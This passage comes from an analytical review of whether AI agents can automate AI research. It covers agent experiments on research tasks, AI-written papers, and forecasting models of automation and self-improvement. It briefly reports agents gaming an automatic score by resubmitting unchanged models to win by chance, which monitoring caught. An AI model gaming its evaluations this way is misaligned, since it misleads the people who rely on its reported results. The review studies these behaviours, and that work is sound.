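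Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a company could afford many more attempts from agents than from staff.

The team also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. However, the agents could abandon a poor starting idea as soon as it scored badly, and a bad choice wasted little time because each test took only half an hour. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that agents no longer need human judgement to choose a direction.

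The existing literature probably mattered more. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one approach based on an influential earlier paper. Removing the agents' survey of earlier research lowered their score from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. This suggests that agents benefit from existing research text even when a program can score their work, but each condition was run only once, so the effect could be chance.

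The agents sometimes cheated. Automatic monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. The team excluded these methods.

In a final experiment, closer to what AI companies do with their own models, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automatic test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. But the test covered only the ten chosen faults, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour.

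### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program could score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents could not have found online, and had the papers' authors grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike the data it has seen.

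For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. It did all the engineering. It surveyed the literature, repaired faults in its computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a formatted paper. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend a deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

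The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet they praised the literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. The agents failed when those ideas ran into problems. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. Within 14 hours, the agent working on tables had dropped every detection method it had thought of, mostly after small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work, which one author called a "'proof by example' fallacy".

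Both agents stopped before spending half of their budget for model use. When they asked for a self-review, AI reviewers rejected every draft of the personas paper and the tables paper. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but they never started over with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw nearly all the same problems, though that agent found a better dataset.

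Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The original authors had also spent months on their papers. The core team includes Narayanan and others who doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, but it published the reviews and most of its records so that others can check them. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some.

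Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. An agent called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues think this is weak evidence because conference reviews are inconsistent. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they estimated that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

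### Which parts of research have advanced

In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy lists three requirements for practising a task: a model can start it afresh, try it many times cheaply, and receive an automatic score. Sorting the tests by whether research work meets these requirements gives a fairly clear pattern:

| Part of the work | Quick automatic score? | How agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiments | Yes, largely | Did all of it on two research questions |
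| Reducing a measured fault in a small model | Yes | Beat researchers who could not revise their ideas |
| Speeding up a small training run | Yes | Gained 1 to 1.5%, then fell behind people |
| Surveying papers and proposing first ideas | No | Did well, according to the original authors |
| Redesigning a failed study or starting again | No | Failed with two different models |
| Choosing the research question | No | No test covered it |

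Agents did well at surveying papers and proposing first ideas even without a score, probably because published research contains many examples of finished surveys and plausible ideas. They failed at abandoning approaches, apparently because published research contains far fewer examples of researchers doing so.

The speedrun shows that an automatic score is not enough on its own. Agents could check every change within minutes, but they stopped finding good ones well before people would have. Such a score helps an agent choose among its ideas, but contributors to the speedrun said finding ideas was the hard part.

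In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, which used tasks with quick feedback, Opus 5.5 chose and interpreted experiments more efficiently than the best human attempt. This suggests that current models are capable of research judgement, and that the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues struggled partly because feedback was slow and disputable. But Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, so the two results don't settle how much the feedback mattered.

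Searching by trial and error costs far more as the experiments grow. About 150 attempts at one of the ten faults, each using one chip for half an hour, take 75 chip-hours. That costs $225 at $3 an hour, roughly the price of a similar chip when Karpathy released nanochat. If each attempt needed 1,000 chips for a week, 150 attempts would take about 25 million chip-hours and cost about $76 million. METR expects improvements in later training and in running finished models to be cheap to check, while a new pretraining method may need millions of dollars of computing before anyone knows whether it works at full scale.

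How much this matters to AI companies depends on how much of their research consists of improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share, and they accept that companies might automate much of AI development without agents that can write a good conference paper. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents can already do a large part of the work. But if progress depends on a few good decisions about large experiments, success on measurable problems is much weaker evidence that agents can do it.

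When research has no score, agents may also be wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some safety research is so hard to judge that people and AI reviewers could miss the same serious errors. A company might then trust a safety method that does not work.

Companies could try to use AI reviewers to score open-ended research, as they have done for other tasks with written rubrics. Kirgis and colleagues think this is plausible because the AI reviewers' verdicts broadly agreed with those of the human authors. But both finished papers were bad, so the test could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

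## How timeline forecasts build in the order of milestones

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated usually assume that coding or research will come before most office work, then calculate a date for each. They therefore can't explain why programming came early, but they can show how much depends on the order and whether the calculations include focused effort, data supply or intrinsic difficulty.

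### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In his model, AI's abilities depend on "effective compute", which is the computing power of the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Halving the calculations an algorithm needs counts as much as doubling the number of chips.

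Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, a training run would need 10³² calculations to produce AI that could do 20% of the work, and 10³⁶ to produce AI that could do all of it. The second number is 10,000 times the first, though he thought anything from about 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He estimated that going from 20% to all of the work would take about 12 years if people did all the research themselves.

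AI shortens that time by doing some of the research. In Davidson's model, if AI can do a fraction x of research tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. On Davidson's best guess, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − x)³ even with unlimited copies of the AI, because the tasks that only people can do still limit the pace. Research goes 1.25 to 2 times as fast if AI can do 20% of the tasks, and 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast if it can do 40%.

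Davidson assumed that research on AI software and chips needs somewhat less effective compute to automate than the rest of the economy does. For example, he suggested that AI might already do 40% of research tasks by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work. In his best-guess run, AI's help cut the 12 years to about five. The median across 10,000 simulations with different inputs was about three years.

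*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate equations for ordinary goods and services, chip research and software research, none of which includes training data. Davidson lists this as a limitation, along with the model's omission of companies' incentives to invest. The model therefore gives research a head start without explaining why. Davidson does say that companies might use AI for research sooner because internal use faces fewer regulations and no distrustful customers.

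### Removing the head start

None of the models in this section has a parameter for how much developers focus on one skill over another. The closest is the size of the head start that Davidson's model gives research. The effect of changing it is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model. In this version, AI masters tasks at an even rate between 10³² and 10³⁶ calculations, or 20% of tasks for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

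If AI can do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all tasks, research is one tenfold increase in effective compute ahead. AI would then automate research fully at 10³⁵ calculations and everything else at 10³⁶, and the gap between them would be the time that increase takes. In the best-guess run, four tenfold increases took five years, an average of 15 months each. But progress speeds up towards the end. One year before full automation, software efficiency in the simulations doubles every 0.2 years and computing power per dollar doubles every 0.3 years. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about five months.

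| Research tasks AI can do when it can do 20% of all tasks | Saving in compute for research | Gap at the average pace | Gap at the final-year pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 15 months | 5 months |
| 30% | 3.2 times | 7.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 20% | None | None | None |

The table holds the pace fixed, but a smaller head start would also slow progress, because AI would do less of the early research. Davidson reports that allowing for a possible head start shortens the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of all cognitive work from about four years to about three. Removing the head start would therefore close the gap between research and other work and delay full automation by about a year. He ranked the head start fifth among the inputs that most affect the speed of the transition, behind inputs such as the total compute needed and the returns to software research.

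These results don't show what would happen if companies cared less about automating research. The model would give the same dates whether research is ahead because companies concentrate on it or because its tasks are easier, but a change of focus would shrink the head start much more in the first case.

The short gaps also depend on effective compute improving every skill. In Davidson's model, automated researchers produce better algorithms, which improve AI at law as well as at coding. If Reed is right that most occupations lack practice material, better algorithms alone would not close the gap, which could last for years.

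### The automated coder as the first milestone

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its own coding first and its research next. The forecasts behind it started from a "superhuman coder" and then estimated how quickly further progress would follow. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced those forecasts with its *AI Futures Model*. In the new model, AI first automates coding, then automates research judgement, and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

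The group expected full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier models had predicted, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

Coding is a convenient first stage because forecasters can extend a measured trend. The date of the automated coder depends mainly on the time horizon it would need, how quickly horizons are doubling now, and whether the doublings will speed up. If an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, reaching it from Anthropic's twelve hours in early 2026 takes 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 30 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 22 months. If each takes 10% longer, it is about 41.

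The published model is even more sensitive to this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings grows could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The researcher who wrote it suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and would rather estimate directly how much AI speeds up research.

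In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave mid-2028 as his median date for the automated coder, meaning he thought AI was about as likely as not to reach that milestone by then. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Both dates depend on companies continuing to train larger and better models, so a long pause would push them back.

After the automated coder, the speed of progress depends largely on how quickly AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows. If judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, progress can keep accelerating through better judgement alone. Lifland's parameters for the December model gave this a 38% chance. The median simulation took five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median, which allowed for things he thought the model missed, was two years, and Kokotajlo's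 was one and a half.

Tests of research agents partly support forecasts that place judgement after coding. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could do the engineering but could not recover from a failed idea. Claude Opus 5.5, however, did well at choosing small experiments, so coding and some kinds of judgement may advance together, while the ability to make the largest and hardest-to-check decisions may come much later.

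METR's simpler model forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. It treats research judgement and software engineering as one skill, so it can't show whether coding would be automated before judgement. It also doesn't forecast how long general ability would take to follow. A forecaster can therefore predict early research automation without assuming that coding comes first, but such a forecast leaves out what happens in between.

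### Forecasts that start from the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the economic effects of AI automation by combining models of how computing power improves AI, how AI automates work, and how the economy grows. GATE calculates how much people invest and makes it costly to change investment quickly. In Davidson's model, by contrast, spending accelerates at rates he chose, once AI can do about 6% of tasks and investors "wake up" to its potential. Expected returns therefore have some influence over the amount invested in GATE, but which skill to train with that money is a separate choice.

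Automating ordinary work can also affect how far research automation goes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. Progress in one research field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Research is automated well ahead of other work in this example, but the small amount of automation elsewhere helps fund it.

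Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order, with AI automating much ordinary work before it fully automates research. In Davidson's model, this would mean giving research a higher compute requirement than other work, so AI would speed up its own development later. Barnett has not become much more optimistic about self-improvement since, and the newsletter *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that he named "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to it. His objection applies to the whole sequence in the AI Futures model, because automated coders would be less useful if they had to wait for chips or new data.

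### How strong the feedback loop is

All these forecasts depend on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point on Epoch AI's index, comes from a condition with three terms:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

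The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, they estimated that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and assumed that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same amount does too. The research gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

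To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released alongside the preview of Claude Code. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in their work with a recent model. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because research needs more than staff time.

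A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would just meet the condition. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about that size in October 2026, but they did so in informal polls and were using a newer model that presumably scores higher.

The conclusion is just as sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms across the whole training process are improving tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs were also growing tenfold a year, the threshold would rise back to 15%.

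Two of the paper's economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They list reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and chips, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Other forecasters have thought a rapid acceleration unlikely. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

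Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up progress only in the skills that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, than to be broad.

They also expect AI to speed up some parts of model training more than others, so progress could spurt and then stall until AI also improves the slower parts.

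They plan to model the decision to automate AI research and to add Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change. A forecaster could then change what companies expect to gain from each skill and see whether AI research was still automated first.
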